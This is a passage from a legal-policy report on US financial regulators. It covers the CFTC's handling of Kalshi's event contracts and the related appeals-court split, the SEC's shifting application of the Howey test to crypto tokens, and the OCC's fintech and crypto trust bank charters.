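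The CFTC appealed and asked for a stay. On October 2, 2024, the appeals court let Kalshi go ahead, as Ward recounts in *CFTC "Special Rule" Interpretation Led to an October Surprise* (2024). Kalshi could then sell contracts on the presidential election a month before the vote.

While the case was under way, the agency had tried to secure its position by regulation. A rule it proposed in June 2024 defined gaming as staking "something of value" on the outcome of a contest or game, as quoted in Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*. The definition covered elections as well as sports. The proposal would also have declared every contract in the listed categories contrary to the public interest. This would have spared the agency, which faced hundreds of listings, from reviewing contracts one at a time, but it fit awkwardly with the statute's words "may determine".

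The CFTC changed course after the 2024 election brought in new leadership. In January 2025 it had opened a review of two sports contracts, one of them on the winners of certain championships. The exchange refused a request to suspend trading, and the agency never acted to bar the contracts. Later that year it dropped its appeal in the Kalshi case. In February 2026 it withdrew the 2024 proposal and a staff advisory on sports contracts. In the announcement by the CFTC (2026), Chairman Michael Selig called the proposal a "frolic into merit regulation," meaning that the agency had been judging whether products were worthwhile. As of June 2026 the new leadership had opened no reviews under Rule 40.11.

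That month the agency proposed a new version of the rule. It adopted the district court's reading of "involve" and defined gaming as an activity with rules that people engage in for recreation or to entertain others, and whose measurable outcomes depend on luck, skill or athletic ability. This definition covers sports but not elections. Including sports was a concession, because the CFTC and some prediction markets had been arguing in court that the special rule did not apply to sports contracts. But the proposal also made it easier for a gaming contract to pass. Usefulness for hedging or pricing would count heavily in a contract's favor but would no longer be essential, since a contract might serve the public by producing "economically useful or otherwise meaningful information." The agency also said that the statute probably did not allow blanket bans, in which case its own rule had exceeded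 its authority since 2011.

In October 2026 the CFTC turned from the special rule to the definition of a swap. *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that one rule, effective on publication, excluded licensed sportsbooks' wagers from the definition, while a second, proposed rule would include event contracts. Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* describes the aim as confirming that contracts on sports, politics and culture are outside state jurisdiction.

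The agency approved the final version of the June proposal on December 4. According to a letter from Kalshi's lawyer that Sieroty quotes, contracts on the overall results of professional and college games are "unlikely to be found to be contrary to the public interest" if the exchange has suitable safeguards. The agency considers contracts on injuries, referees' decisions, fights, school sports and single actions by particular players likely to be contrary to the public interest, and one person could easily rig several of these. It expects to block the overwhelming majority of contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the *Federal Register*.

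| Position | Contract on an election | Contract on a football result |
|---|---|---|
| CFTC staff draft, 2020 | Not at issue | Gaming, and not allowed |
| CFTC order, 2023 | Gaming, and not allowed | Not at issue |
| District court, 2024 | Not gaming, so allowed | Not at issue |
| CFTC proposal, 2024 | Gaming, and not allowed | Gaming, and not allowed |
| CFTC final rule, 2026 | Not gaming, so allowed | Gaming, but usually allowed |

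The CFTC's history with event contracts includes both overreach and non-use. Exchanges moved first by certifying products that a 2010 law had empowered the agency to stop. The agency used that power against election contracts, relying on a weak reading of the law, and lost. It then left the power unused on sports contracts, which fit the word "gaming" much better, while claiming exclusive authority over event contracts. Other regulators can still act when an agency merely leaves a power unused, but the CFTC's claim would stop states from enforcing their gambling laws against these contracts.

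### The appeals courts

Several states responded by enforcing their gambling laws against Kalshi, which argues that federal law overrides those laws. Four federal appeals courts had ruled on the dispute by the end of November 2026, and only one had sided with Kalshi.

The Third Circuit ruled first, deciding for Kalshi by two votes to one on April 6 in a case from New Jersey. It treated the contracts as swaps on a registered exchange and held that only the CFTC may oversee them. The court relied partly on the agency's history, reasoning that Congress set up the CFTC in 1974 to "do away with the patchwork of state regulations" on futures trading.

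On August 28 the Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result in a case from Nevada. The two courts disagreed first about how to classify the contracts. The Ninth Circuit held that sports contracts are sports wagers, not swaps, but sent the question of election contracts back to the lower court. Some event contracts could therefore be classified as swaps and others not.

The Third and Ninth Circuits also disagreed about who has authority. The Third Circuit concluded that federal control of the exchange excluded state gambling law, while the Ninth concluded that Nevada could apply its gambling law to Kalshi's sports contracts as it does to other sports bets. In September the Ninth Circuit added that two Native American tribes were likely to succeed in claiming that Kalshi's contracts violated the federal law on gaming on their lands, which the derivatives statute does not displace.

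The agency's 2011 regulation, Rule 40.11, also hurt Kalshi's case in the Ninth Circuit. The judges read the rule as a categorical ban on gaming contracts, as its text provides, even though the CFTC had never applied it that way. They said this holding would last until the agency amended the rule as it had proposed. Kalshi's lawyer, William Havemann, therefore wrote to the court in December that the final rule "renders the point moot." He is probably right about Rule 40.11, but the final rule does not overcome the holding that sports contracts are not swaps, because an agency cannot use a regulation to add to a statute what it leaves out.

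The Sixth Circuit was the third to rule, deciding unanimously on September 25 that Ohio and Tennessee could enforce their gambling laws. It held that sports contracts are not swaps and, as Tupikova reported in *Sixth Circuit Rules 3-0 That Ohio and Tennessee Can Enforce Gambling Law* (2026), that federal commodities law would not shield them from state gambling law even if they were. This second holding makes the CFTC's October proposal less useful to Kalshi, since a broader definition of "swap" would not overcome it. Kalshi nevertheless asked the full Sixth Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the proposed rules "substantially undermine" the decision, according to Law360's *Kalshi Seeks Full 6th Circ. Review Of Sports Contract Ruling*.

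In November the Fourth Circuit also refused to protect Kalshi, this time from Maryland's gambling law. The vote was two to one (Halvorsen, *Fourth Circuit backs Maryland against Kalshi in markets case*, 2026). But the two judges in the majority gave different reasons, so the decision is a weaker precedent than the result suggests.

| Court | Are sports contracts swaps? | Can the state enforce its gambling law? |
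|---|---|---|
| Third Circuit (New Jersey) | Yes | No |
| Ninth Circuit (Nevada) | No | Yes |
| Sixth Circuit (Ohio, Tennessee) | No | Yes, and it could even if they were |
| Fourth Circuit (Maryland) | No single majority rationale | Yes |

### The arguments for federal and state authority

Kalshi and the CFTC have a strong textual argument. Congress chose a definition based on events and their economic consequences, and many sports events have such consequences. Congress also named what it wanted to exclude from the CFTC's authority. The definition of a commodity covers practically everything except onions and box-office receipts, and the agency infers that courts should not add exceptions.

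They also rely on the special rule. In its May 2025 brief in the Maryland case, Kalshi argues that Congress would not have listed gaming among the subjects of event contracts unless it understood that such contracts were swaps. The listing shows that Congress expected gaming contracts to appear on federal exchanges, but it is weaker evidence that they are swaps than Kalshi suggests. The special rule applies to "agreements, contracts, transactions, or swaps", so it could cover a gaming contract that is not a swap. The CFTC says that an exchange could structure an event contract as a future.

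The states can answer that giving the Commission power to refuse gaming contracts suggests Congress distrusted them. Dechert quotes a stated intent behind the provision to "prevent gambling through the futures markets." It would be odd to read a safeguard against gambling on futures exchanges as proof that Congress had opened them to gambling nationwide.

The states can also point to the consequences of the federal reading. In her petition to the Supreme Court, New Jersey's attorney general, Jennifer Davenport, asked whether licensed sportsbooks had been breaking federal law for 16 years (Dorson, 2026). If a bet on a game is a swap, the sportsbooks had been selling swaps to the public since 2010 without registering as exchanges. She also asked whether any company could escape state gambling law by registering with the CFTC. CME Group, a large operator of futures exchanges, has likewise objected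 that not everything is a swap. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in the cigarette case, where it rejected a plausible reading of a definition because of what it would do to the rest of the law.

The CFTC's October rule on sportsbooks responds to this objection but creates another difficulty. A sportsbook bet and a Kalshi contract can depend on the same game, and the statutory words about events and consequences apply equally to both. The CFTC points out that traders set the price on an exchange, whereas a sportsbook typically sets its own odds. This difference is real, but the definition of a swap does not clearly make that distinction.

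There is also a policy argument for federal oversight: prediction markets produce information. The CFTC cites Federal Reserve research on Kalshi's macroeconomic markets, which found that prices may quickly reflect new information and show the range of likely outcomes better than surveys or traditional derivatives. It adds that traders can hedge risks for which no other instrument exists, and that a ban could drive them to less regulated markets overseas.

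The evidence is best for economic events, but most of the trading has been in sports. Sports contracts made up 91 percent of Kalshi's volume at the start of 2026 and 58 percent in November. The agency suggests that prices on a team's prospects could help local hotels and restaurants plan. That is plausible for a contract on whether the team reaches the playoffs, but much less so for one on the total points in a game, a type that the agency's staff wanted to block in 2020. Few sports results would fail the new standard, because it accepts "otherwise meaningful information" as a public benefit.

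States also want to keep their own safeguards. When New Jersey lost in the Third Circuit, Davenport mentioned protection against addiction and insider trading, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kalshi Stays Free of New Jersey Regs With Appeals Court Win* (2026). The CFTC polices manipulation and the misuse of inside information, so federal and state protections overlap considerably there, but the public-interest factors in its new rule include nothing comparable on addiction. However, an exchange with a single national pool of buyers and sellers cannot easily follow fifty sets of gambling rules, and Congress created the CFTC in 1974 to solve that kind of problem.

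### The Supreme Court petitions

New Jersey asked the U.S. Supreme Court on September 2 to review the Third Circuit's decision. The docket in *Flaherty v. KalshiEX, LLC* (2026) lists briefs from Ohio with 38 other states, 145 tribes and tribal organizations, the National Football League and the casino industry. Gary Gensler, a former chairman of the CFTC, and Christopher Dodd, the former senator after whom the Dodd-Frank Act is partly named, filed separate briefs.

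Kalshi obtained two extensions, to December 7, and then asked the Supreme Court to reject New Jersey's petition. *Kalshi Tells Supreme Court New Jersey Petition Is Premature* (Tupikova, 2026) reports Kalshi's argument that the lower courts should consider the CFTC's new rules first. Yet Kalshi is also preparing its own petition against the Ninth Circuit's ruling, and Havemann told the Ninth Circuit that the final rule shows how substantial the questions are. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since Kalshi won the New Jersey case and lost in the Ninth Circuit. Delay would leave the New Jersey victory in place and give the new rule time to take effect.

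The Court has not said whether it will hear either case, though a split among the appeals courts makes review more likely. If it hears one, *Loper Bright* requires the justices to decide for themselves what "swap" means, and the agency's changes of position since 2020 give them reason to put little weight on its current view.

The December rule would govern few sports contracts if the states won. If Kalshi won, the special rule would become one of the main limits on which sports contracts an exchange can sell nationwide. Only the CFTC could then apply that limit, and because Congress wrote that the agency "may" act, a state that wanted a contract stopped would have little way to make it do so.

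## Crypto assets and the Securities and Exchange Commission

While the argument over event contracts depends largely on a definition Congress wrote in 2010, the SEC has had to apply a definition from 1933 to crypto assets. The Supreme Court interpreted the most important part of that definition in a case about orange groves.

A crypto asset, or token, is a digital unit of value recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Developers often sell tokens to pay for a network they are building, and buyers can trade them on exchanges such as Coinbase, the largest in the United States. If a developer's sale of tokens counts as a sale of securities, the developer must register it with the SEC and publish details of the business, unless an exemption applies. An exchange where securities are traded must also register.

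### The *Howey* test

The 1933 definition of a security is a long list that includes stocks, bonds, shares in oil and gas rights, and the "investment contract", a term that neither Congress nor the SEC has defined. The Supreme Court defined it in *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.* (1946). The Howey company sold strips of a Florida citrus grove, and most buyers also hired a related firm to tend the trees, sell the fruit and pay them a share of the profits. Although the buyers had formally bought land, the Court looked at the whole arrangement and held that the company had sold them securities.

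The SEC and CFTC's *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026) sets out the *Howey* test, under which an investment contract exists when a person invests money in a common enterprise and reasonably expects profits from the efforts of others. An enterprise is usually common because the seller pools the buyers' money, so they gain or lose together. Someone who buys a thing to use it, such as a farmer who buys a grove, does not expect profits in this sense. The efforts must be managerial work that affects whether the venture succeeds, so routine technical or clerical work does not count.

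Suppose a company sells 10 million tokens at $1 each to pay for a file-storage network it has not yet built. It tells buyers that customers will one day pay for storage in tokens, and that the tokens will rise in value as the network grows. A year later, one of the buyers sells 1,000 tokens to a stranger through an exchange for $3 each. Eventually the network runs by itself and the company closes.

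| Element | Buying from the company | Buying on the exchange | Buying after the company closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment of money | Yes | Yes, but an earlier buyer receives it | Yes, but an earlier buyer receives it |
| Common enterprise | Yes, the company pools the money | Disputed | Doubtful |
| Expectation of profit | Yes, for most buyers | Yes, for most buyers | Mixed, since some buyers want storage |
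| Efforts of others | Yes, the company must build the network | Disputed | Probably not |

The company's own sale meets the test easily. A trade on an exchange is harder to classify because the buyer has no contract with the company and pays it nothing. The buyer may be counting on the company to finish the network, or may just be betting that the price will keep rising. A judge has to work out what buyers could reasonably expect, mostly from what the company told the public. The answer can also change once the company finishes its work, even if the token stays the same.

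### Enforcement from 2017

The SEC set out its position on tokens in a July 2017 report on The DAO, an unincorporated investment fund that ran on software. It concluded that The DAO's tokens were securities, partly because buyers relied on the work of Slock.it, the German company that had created and promoted the fund, but it brought no charges. The report was not a rule, and the SEC did not ask for comments before publishing it. The SEC nevertheless used it to tell developers that the 1946 Howey test applied to them.

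Over the next few years the SEC applied the test mostly through lawsuits. According to Greenberg Traurig, it won cases against Telegram, Kik and LBRY, developers that had sold tokens to fund their own projects. Critics, including some SEC commissioners, called this "regulation by enforcement" and argued that the agency should have written rules suited to crypto instead.

The SEC then brought cases about exchange trading, where the test's result is less certain. Three judges in the same Manhattan courthouse ruled on the issue within nine months.

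Judge Analisa Torres ruled first, in July 2023, in the SEC's case against Ripple Labs over its token XRP. She held that Ripple's sales of $728 million of XRP to hedge funds and other institutions under written contracts were investment contracts, but that sales to the public through exchanges by Ripple and its executives were not. The exchange sales came to more than $1 billion, according to ArentFox Schiff's *SDNY's Ripple Decision Could Have a Rippling Effect on SEC Enforcement Actions*. Buyers on an exchange did not know who was selling to them, and, as the National Law Review explains, Torres found no evidence that they expected to profit from Ripple's efforts as the institutions did. The ruling protects hedge funds better than ordinary buyers, an odd result for a law meant to protect the public. The ruling did not cover resales between members of the public.

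Eighteen days later, Judge Jed Rakoff declined to follow that reasoning in the SEC's case against Terraform Labs, whose tokens had lost about $40 billion in value in May 2022. In his view, *Howey* made no distinction between people who buy from a developer and people who buy on an exchange, since the developer's public promises can lead both to expect profits. In December 2023 he ruled that Terraform's tokens were investment contracts.

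The third case had the widest reach because the defendant was an exchange. The SEC sued Coinbase in June 2023 over 13 of the tokens it listed. Coinbase replied that an investment contract requires a contract, and that its customers had none with the developers. In March 2024, Judge Katherine Polk Failla allowed most of the case to proceed, writing that the transactions "fall comfortably within the framework" that courts had used for nearly eighty years (*Securities and Exchange Commission v. Coinbase, Inc. et al*, 2024). She reasoned that buyers respond to "the promises and offers made by issuers to the investing public" whether they buy from the issuer or on an exchange (quoted in Duane Morris, *Coinbase Effort to Dismiss SEC Suit Falls Short*, 2024). According to Norton Rose Fulbright, developers had advertised that they would put money from token sales back into their networks, which would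 make the tokens more valuable.

Failla also let the SEC pursue its claim about Coinbase's staking program, in which the company pooled customers' tokens and committed them to running blockchains in return for rewards, of which it kept 25 or 35 percent. But she dismissed a claim about its Wallet software, which customers use to hold their own tokens.

Torres and Rakoff disagreed directly about exchange buyers. Failla's ruling is easier to reconcile with Torres's because it came at an earlier stage of litigation, when Failla had to assume the SEC's allegations were true. Torres ruled after examining the evidence about what XRP buyers expected.

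### Why the major questions defense failed

Crypto firms also relied on the major questions doctrine. Coinbase argued that the SEC was claiming power over a "significant portion of the American economy", as Blockworks' *Crypto Industry Bets on New Supreme Court Doctrine to Push SEC Out* (2023) reports. The defense failed when it was first tested, in the Terraform case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Companies Push High Court Doctrine Despite Terra Setback* (2023). Failla later rejected it too, for two reasons.

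She found, as Rakoff had, that the crypto industry was sizable but not comparable to the industries in the Supreme Court's major questions cases, such as energy and tobacco. She gave more weight to her finding that the SEC was not claiming a new kind of power. Congress had told it to regulate nearly anything that people sell as an investment, and it was enforcing that law in the usual way.

The argument from market size could weaken if the crypto market keeps growing. The argument from continuity would still hold, and it explains why the SEC fared better than FDA did with cigarettes. The SEC had been applying *Howey* to unfamiliar schemes since 1946, while FDA had long disclaimed authority over cigarettes. An agency with a broad definition therefore has a stronger claim to authority over a new product if it has used that definition regularly.

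### For and against the flexible test

The Supreme Court intended the *Howey* test to be flexible, "capable of adaptation to meet the countless and variable schemes" that promoters devise. In a later case, it explained that sellers could escape a more precise definition by creating new instruments. Crypto tokens are one such instrument. No item on the Securities Act of 1933's list of securities specifically describes them, so without the words "investment contract" developers could have raised money from the public with no duty to disclose anything until Congress acted.

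The test also protected some investors. In 2020 the SEC obtained a court order before Telegram delivered its tokens, and the company agreed to return more than $1.2 billion to buyers. Terraform is a weaker example because the SEC sued nine months after the collapse, when it could punish the company but not prevent the losses. Other regulators thought existing law applied to crypto firms. Kentucky's securities regulator filed its own complaint against Coinbase on the same day as the SEC, according to a brief by NASAA (2023), the association of state securities regulators.

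Firms objected that they had no fair notice of what the law required. This is unconvincing for developers raising money, who knew the SEC's view after the DAO report. Even Torres agreed with that view about Ripple's sales to institutions. The objection is much stronger for exchanges, because two judges in the same courthouse gave opposite answers within three weeks. Lawsuits were also a slow way to settle which tokens were securities. The SEC's complaint against Coinbase named 13 assets, about 5 percent of the roughly 254 that the company listed in March 2023. Even if the SEC had won on all 13, Coinbase would have had to guess about the rest.

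Crypto companies also complained that they had no workable way to register. Coinbase acted as a broker, an exchange and a clearing agency (which settles trades), functions that different firms usually perform in securities markets. A network that no company controls may have nobody who can file the required disclosures. Coinbase asked the SEC for new rules in July 2022, and the agency refused. In January 2025 the Third Circuit found that the SEC had not adequately explained its refusal, but declined to order the agency to write rules.

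Gary Gensler, who led the SEC during the exchange lawsuits, answered such criticism by saying that everything the agency did rested on "the authorities Congress has given us." That may well have been true of its power to sue, but a flexible definition only determines whether the law covers a product. It does not adapt the resulting duties to that product, and an agency that extends its reach without adapting them can end up imposing a ban that Congress never voted for.

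Senator Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, argued in a court brief that the SEC's "legislation-by-enforcement" was undermining efforts in Congress to write a crypto law.

### The reversal

The SEC changed its approach to crypto as soon as its leadership changed. On January 21, 2025, the day after President Trump took office, acting chairman Mark Uyeda, who had criticized the earlier approach, set up a Crypto Task Force to clarify how securities law applies to crypto. The agency dropped its case against Coinbase the next month. In August, the SEC and Ripple dropped their appeals, so the federal appeals court in New York did not get to resolve the disagreement about exchange sales in either case.

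The task force received more than 300 written submissions, and in March 2026 the SEC published a formal interpretation. It sorts crypto assets into five categories:

| Category | What it covers | Is it a security? |
|---|---|---|
| Digital commodities | Tokens that get their value from a working network and from supply and demand | No |
| Digital collectibles | Artwork, game items, and "meme coins" based on jokes or trends | No |
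| Digital tools | Tokens with a practical function | No |
| Stablecoins | Tokens designed to keep a steady value | Depends on the token |
| Digital securities | Stocks, bonds and other securities in digital form | Yes |

The SEC named 16 examples of digital commodities, including Bitcoin, XRP, Solana and Cardano. In 2023 it had accused Coinbase of trading 13 tokens as unregistered securities, including Solana and Cardano. Their networks may have developed since, but Congress had not changed the definition of a security, and the *Howey* test was the same.

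The SEC gives up less authority in the interpretation than the list suggests. The interpretation distinguishes a token from the way it is sold, just as the land in *Howey* was not a security although the investment scheme was. The file-storage company's first sale would therefore still be an investment contract. The token would stop being subject to that contract once the company kept its promises, or failed to keep them in circumstances the interpretation describes. This reasoning lets the SEC classify LBRY's token as a digital commodity even though it won its case against LBRY.

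An SEC interpretation is only guidance. The agency acknowledges that *Howey* remains binding and that it may revise its own views. Judges can also disagree with the interpretation, and after *Loper Bright* they do not have to defer to it.

Private lawsuits may soon test this, and new leaders at the SEC cannot stop them the way they can stop the agency's own lawsuits. Customers are suing Coinbase over 60 tokens, at least eight of which the SEC now considers digital commodities. In July 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer ruled in *Underwood v. Coinbase Global, Inc.* (2026) that Coinbase was not legally the seller when it matched one customer with another, which removed about 99.97 percent of the trading from the case. Coinbase was the seller when it filled orders from its own stock of tokens, so the claims over those trades, worth at least $178 million, can continue. The court has yet to decide whether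 any of the 60 tokens is a security.

In August 2026 the SEC proposed a set of rules called Regulation Crypto Assets, which would give developers the route they said was missing. One exemption from registration would let a developer raise up to $5 million over four years, and another up to $75 million a year, as WilmerHale's *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026) describes. A developer could also end a token's connection to an investment contract by certifying that it had finished its promised work or permanently stopped. Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposes "Regulation Crypto Assets"* (2026) adds that the rules would displace many state registration requirements. Reed Smith's *SEC Proposes New Crypto Offering Framework* (2026) treats the proposal as an admission that the existing system suited crypto badly. But the admission comes from critics of the old approach, so it does not show that Gensler's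 SEC had no other way to make registration work.

### The agreement with the CFTC

A token that is not a security may be a commodity, which would bring it within the CFTC's authority. The CFTC joined the March 2026 interpretation and said it would apply its own statute consistently with that interpretation. On March 11 the two agencies had signed a memorandum of understanding, which replaced one from 2018. They agreed to clarify product definitions through joint interpretations and rules, according to A&O Shearman's *SEC And CFTC Enter Memorandum Of Understanding To Promote Cross Agency Collaboration*.

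The memorandum is not binding and does not change either agency's powers (Foley, 2026). When commodities are traded for cash, the CFTC can pursue fraud and manipulation but generally cannot require exchanges to register. Moving a token out of the SEC's authority therefore leaves most of its trading without ongoing federal supervision. Only Congress can give the CFTC the power to require registration, even if the two agencies agree on where the boundary between them lies.

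### What Congress has done

Congress filled part of the gap with the GENIUS Act, which became law on July 18, 2025. The Act covers payment stablecoins, which are tokens used for payments that the issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount, such as one dollar. It limits who may issue them and requires issuers to hold safe reserves worth at least as much as the tokens in circulation. Under the Act, a payment stablecoin from a permitted issuer is neither a security nor a commodity, so neither the SEC nor the CFTC can claim authority over it by reading those terms broadly. Banking regulators are the main supervisors.

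The larger bill is the *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*, or CLARITY Act, which the House of Representatives passed in July 2025. It would divide other tokens between the SEC and the CFTC according to their nature and stage of development, and would create a registration system for exchanges, brokers and dealers in digital commodities. It would also set up a procedure for certifying a blockchain as "mature", after which its token would move from the SEC's authority to the CFTC's. This would replace an uncertain judgment about what buyers expected with a formal, public decision.

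On September 15, 2026, the Senate voted 49 to 50 on a motion to begin considering the bill, short of the 60 votes the motion needed. *The Big Crypto Whiff* (Davis-Diver, 2026) attributes the defeat to Democrats and a small group of Republicans, who held out despite the industry's record spending on the midterm elections. Lummis was still arguing for the bill in November (EconoTimes, *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback*, 2026). As of early December, the bill remains stalled, and it will lapse if the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends in January.

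The GENIUS Act became law almost eight years after the DAO report, and it covers only one kind of token. Congress has still not passed a statute for most other tokens after more than nine years. For tobacco, thirteen years passed between the FDA's 1996 rules and the 2009 law. A drafter who leaves new products for Congress to address later should expect a similar wait.

The SEC didn't have to wait for a new law to regulate tokens, because it could apply the existing term "investment contract" to them. But its next leaders could use the same term to reach different conclusions about some of the same tokens. A later administration could withdraw the 2026 interpretation just as easily. Regulation Crypto Assets would be harder to undo if the SEC adopts it, because repealing a rule requires public notice, comments and reasons. A statute would be even harder to undo, which helps explain why the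 industry spent so heavily on the CLARITY Act even after the SEC had given it much of what it wanted.

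## Fintech companies, bank charters and consumer finance supervision

The SEC and the CFTC were deciding whether existing duties applied to new products, whereas the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the national bank regulator, faced companies asking for a license that Congress had designed in the 1860s for ordinary banks. These financial technology, or "fintech", companies lend or move money through apps and websites. Meanwhile, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) wanted to supervise companies of the same kind, and some of them sued to stop it.

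The OCC's case is the closest of the financial cases to an AI licensing regime, because the regulator decides firm by firm who may operate and on what conditions.

### What a national bank charter grants

A company without a bank charter usually needs licenses from dozens of states to lend or transfer money nationwide. The OCC's *Exploring Special Purpose National Bank Charters for Fintech Companies* (2016) explains that a national bank does not need these licenses. State officials also have only limited power to inspect national banks, though state laws on discrimination, debt collection, taxes and crime generally still apply to them.

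Federal law also lets a national bank charge borrowers in any state the interest rate its home state allows. New York makes it a crime to charge more than 25 percent a year on most consumer loans. A national bank in Utah, which sets no general limit, could charge a New Yorker 30 percent. When the OCC charters a new kind of lender, New York therefore loses control over the interest rate that lender charges.

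In return for its charter, the bank accepts federal examination, limits on how much it lends to one borrower, and rules against money laundering. But some banking laws apply only to banks with federal deposit insurance, including the Community Reinvestment Act, which pushes banks to serve poorer areas, and the law on how the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) winds up a failed bank. The OCC planned to fill such gaps by attaching conditions to individual charters. A licensing agency can adapt old duties to a new firm because the firm needs its approval. The drawback is that the firm's obligations then depend partly on what the agency chooses to require.

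### The charter for firms that take no deposits

The National Bank Act lets the OCC charter companies to carry on "the business of banking" but does not define that phrase. Under the OCC's own regulation, a special purpose bank that does more than trust work must receive deposits, pay checks or lend money. In December 2016 Comptroller Thomas Curry proposed to offer special purpose charters to fintech firms. An online lender would qualify even if it took no deposits. A payments company might also qualify, because the OCC considered electronic payments "the modern equivalent of paying checks."

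State regulators objected that a bank has to take deposits, and their organization, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), still makes that argument. In a letter to the OCC, CSBS (2026) contends that a list of things banks may do does not define a bank. The OCC has also allowed national banks to provide courier services and internet access, so by the OCC's reasoning, it could charter a courier company as a bank. Congress amended the Act when it wanted charters for trust companies and for banks that serve other banks. A Florida federal court reasoned in 1985 that those amendments would have been unnecessary if the OCC already had broad chartering power.

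The courier example is somewhat unfair, since the OCC's regulation requires at least one core banking function. The argument from the amendments is better. The OCC mainly replied that courts have long let the business of banking develop with the economy, citing a 1995 Supreme Court decision that let national banks sell annuities. But that decision concerned what an existing bank may sell, and it relied on the deference to agencies that *Loper Bright* has since ended.

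The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) and the New York State Department of Financial Services both sued the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) in 2017. Judges dismissed the cases as premature because the OCC had not yet decided to accept applications. The OCC decided to accept them in July 2018, and both sued again. A judge dismissed the second CSBS suit as premature too, but New York won in 2019, when the trial judge held that the "business of banking" requires taking deposits. According to *Second Circuit Dismisses New York DFS Lawsuit*, by Denerstein, Shapiro and Rokosky, that decision shifted power toward state regulators.

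In June 2021 the federal appeals court in New York reversed the decision because the state had not alleged a sufficient injury to bring the case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Second Circuit Dismisses New York State Challenge to OCC's Fintech Charter Authority* (2021). New York had argued that it would lose the power to protect borrowers and the fees it collects from licensed firms. The OCC had not issued any charters under the policy, so the harm was too speculative, as Bloomberg Tax's *National Charter for Fintech Lenders Revived by Second Circuit* (2021) reports. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second Circuit orders dismissal for lack of standing* (2021) notes that the court "express[ed] no view" on the trial judge's reading of what banking means under the Act.

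After four and a half years, the OCC had chartered no banks under the regulation, which it could defend only on procedural grounds. The legal doubt probably discouraged applicants, and without a successful applicant the states could not get a ruling that would settle the doubt. A statute could solve this problem by letting a state challenge a licensing policy as soon as the agency adopts it, although in federal court the state would still have to show some concrete harm.

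### Trust charters for crypto firms

The OCC had more success with the trust bank charter, which Congress had explicitly provided for. According to Davis Polk, Congress amended the National Bank Act in 1978 to allow national banks whose operations are "limited to those of a trust company and activities related thereto." A trust company holds and manages assets for other people, typically as a fiduciary, so it must put their interests ahead of its own. A national bank limited to this work usually takes no ordinary deposits and so has no deposit insurance.

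Crypto firms mostly want to hold tokens for customers, which does not always make them fiduciaries. In January 2021 the OCC announced that trust banks did not have to limit themselves to fiduciary work. It did so without public comment, three days before Acting Comptroller Brian Brooks resigned, according to the Independent Community Bankers of America's *Flood of national bank trust charter applications demands policy response from OCC*. The group represents small banks that compete with these firms. Within weeks the OCC conditionally approved charters for Anchorage, Protego and Paxos, but the approvals for Protego and Paxos expired because the firms did not meet all the conditions in time.

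Approvals resumed under Comptroller Jonathan Gould. In December 2025 the OCC conditionally approved Ripple, Circle, Paxos, BitGo and Fidelity (Particle News, *Big banks weigh lawsuit against OCC over crypto trust charters*). Coinbase received preliminary approval on April 2, 2026, though the OCC can still change or withdraw it before the bank opens (CU Times, 2026). In August the OCC gave preliminary approval to World Liberty Financial, a crypto company tied to President Trump's family (Law360, *Trump-Backed Crypto Co. Gets Initial OK For Bank Charter*). Granting licenses, unlike writing general rules, sometimes requires an agency to pass judgment on a company linked to the president.

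The OCC also changed its regulation, which had limited trust banks to "fiduciary activities" and now uses the broader wording of the 1978 statute. The agency proposed the new wording in January 2026 and adopted it unchanged in March, according to Wicker, Witherspoon and colleagues (2026), in *OCC Finalizes Amendments to National Bank Chartering Rule*. State regulators had asked it to add a requirement that trust banks do mainly fiduciary work.

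CSBS and the OCC are closer on the law than their language suggests. CSBS accepts that a trust bank may hold assets in custody as a sideline to its fiduciary business, and the OCC's regulation does not expressly permit a trust bank with no fiduciary business. They disagree about how much of a trust bank's business must be fiduciary, which neither the statute nor the regulation specifies. The OCC can argue that Congress wrote "trust company", not "fiduciary". The states can answer that "trust company" means little if a company can qualify while doing hardly any trust work. Such a company could avoid both the deposit-taking that the states consider essential to a bank and the core functions that the OCC's regulation requires.

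Congress may have helped the OCC in 2025 by passing the GENIUS Act, a stablecoin law that lists uninsured national banks among the firms that may issue stablecoins with the OCC's approval. Lawmakers therefore knew that such banks existed, but they did not say how much trust work these banks must do.

On October 2, 2026, ICBA sued the OCC, arguing that the agency had exceeded its statutory authority by granting trust charters to crypto companies (Williams 2026, *ICBA sues OCC over trust charters*). The case puts 21 charters at risk, and the end of *Chevron* deference makes it easier for ICBA to win (Sanneh 2026, *Post-Chevron landscape gives trust bank challengers the edge*). ICBA is also in a better position than New York was in 2021, because the OCC has now approved actual banks and courts often accept that a business can sue when an agency unlawfully lets in competitors. The OCC may still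 argue that challenges to preliminary approvals are premature.

ICBA's argument that its members will lose deposits to companies that do not bear the same costs is partly a plea for protection from competition. Its warning about failures deserves more weight, because an agency can license a new kind of firm much faster than it can learn to close one down. The OCC "has not managed an uninsured bank receivership in nearly one hundred years", according to the complaint, as quoted in Slashdot's *US Bank Regulator Sued Over Crypto Firm Charters by Community Bank Advocates* (2026).

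Gould replies that bringing compliant fintech firms into the banking system is essential for oversight, according to American Banker's *Bank trade group opposes Coinbase charter application*. This argument is persuasive for a firm that would otherwise operate with little supervision, but less so for one that already holds state licenses, because the charter would free it from many state rules without imposing all the rules a full bank must follow. Gould also argues that banking needs new entrants because almost half of community banks have closed since the financial crisis. The lawsuit has not slowed the agency. In November, Gould promised to "double down" and reported 28 approved charter applications of all kinds in two years, with several dozen more under way, according to Newsroom America's *OCC's Gould Vows to 'Double Down' on Deregulation* (2026).

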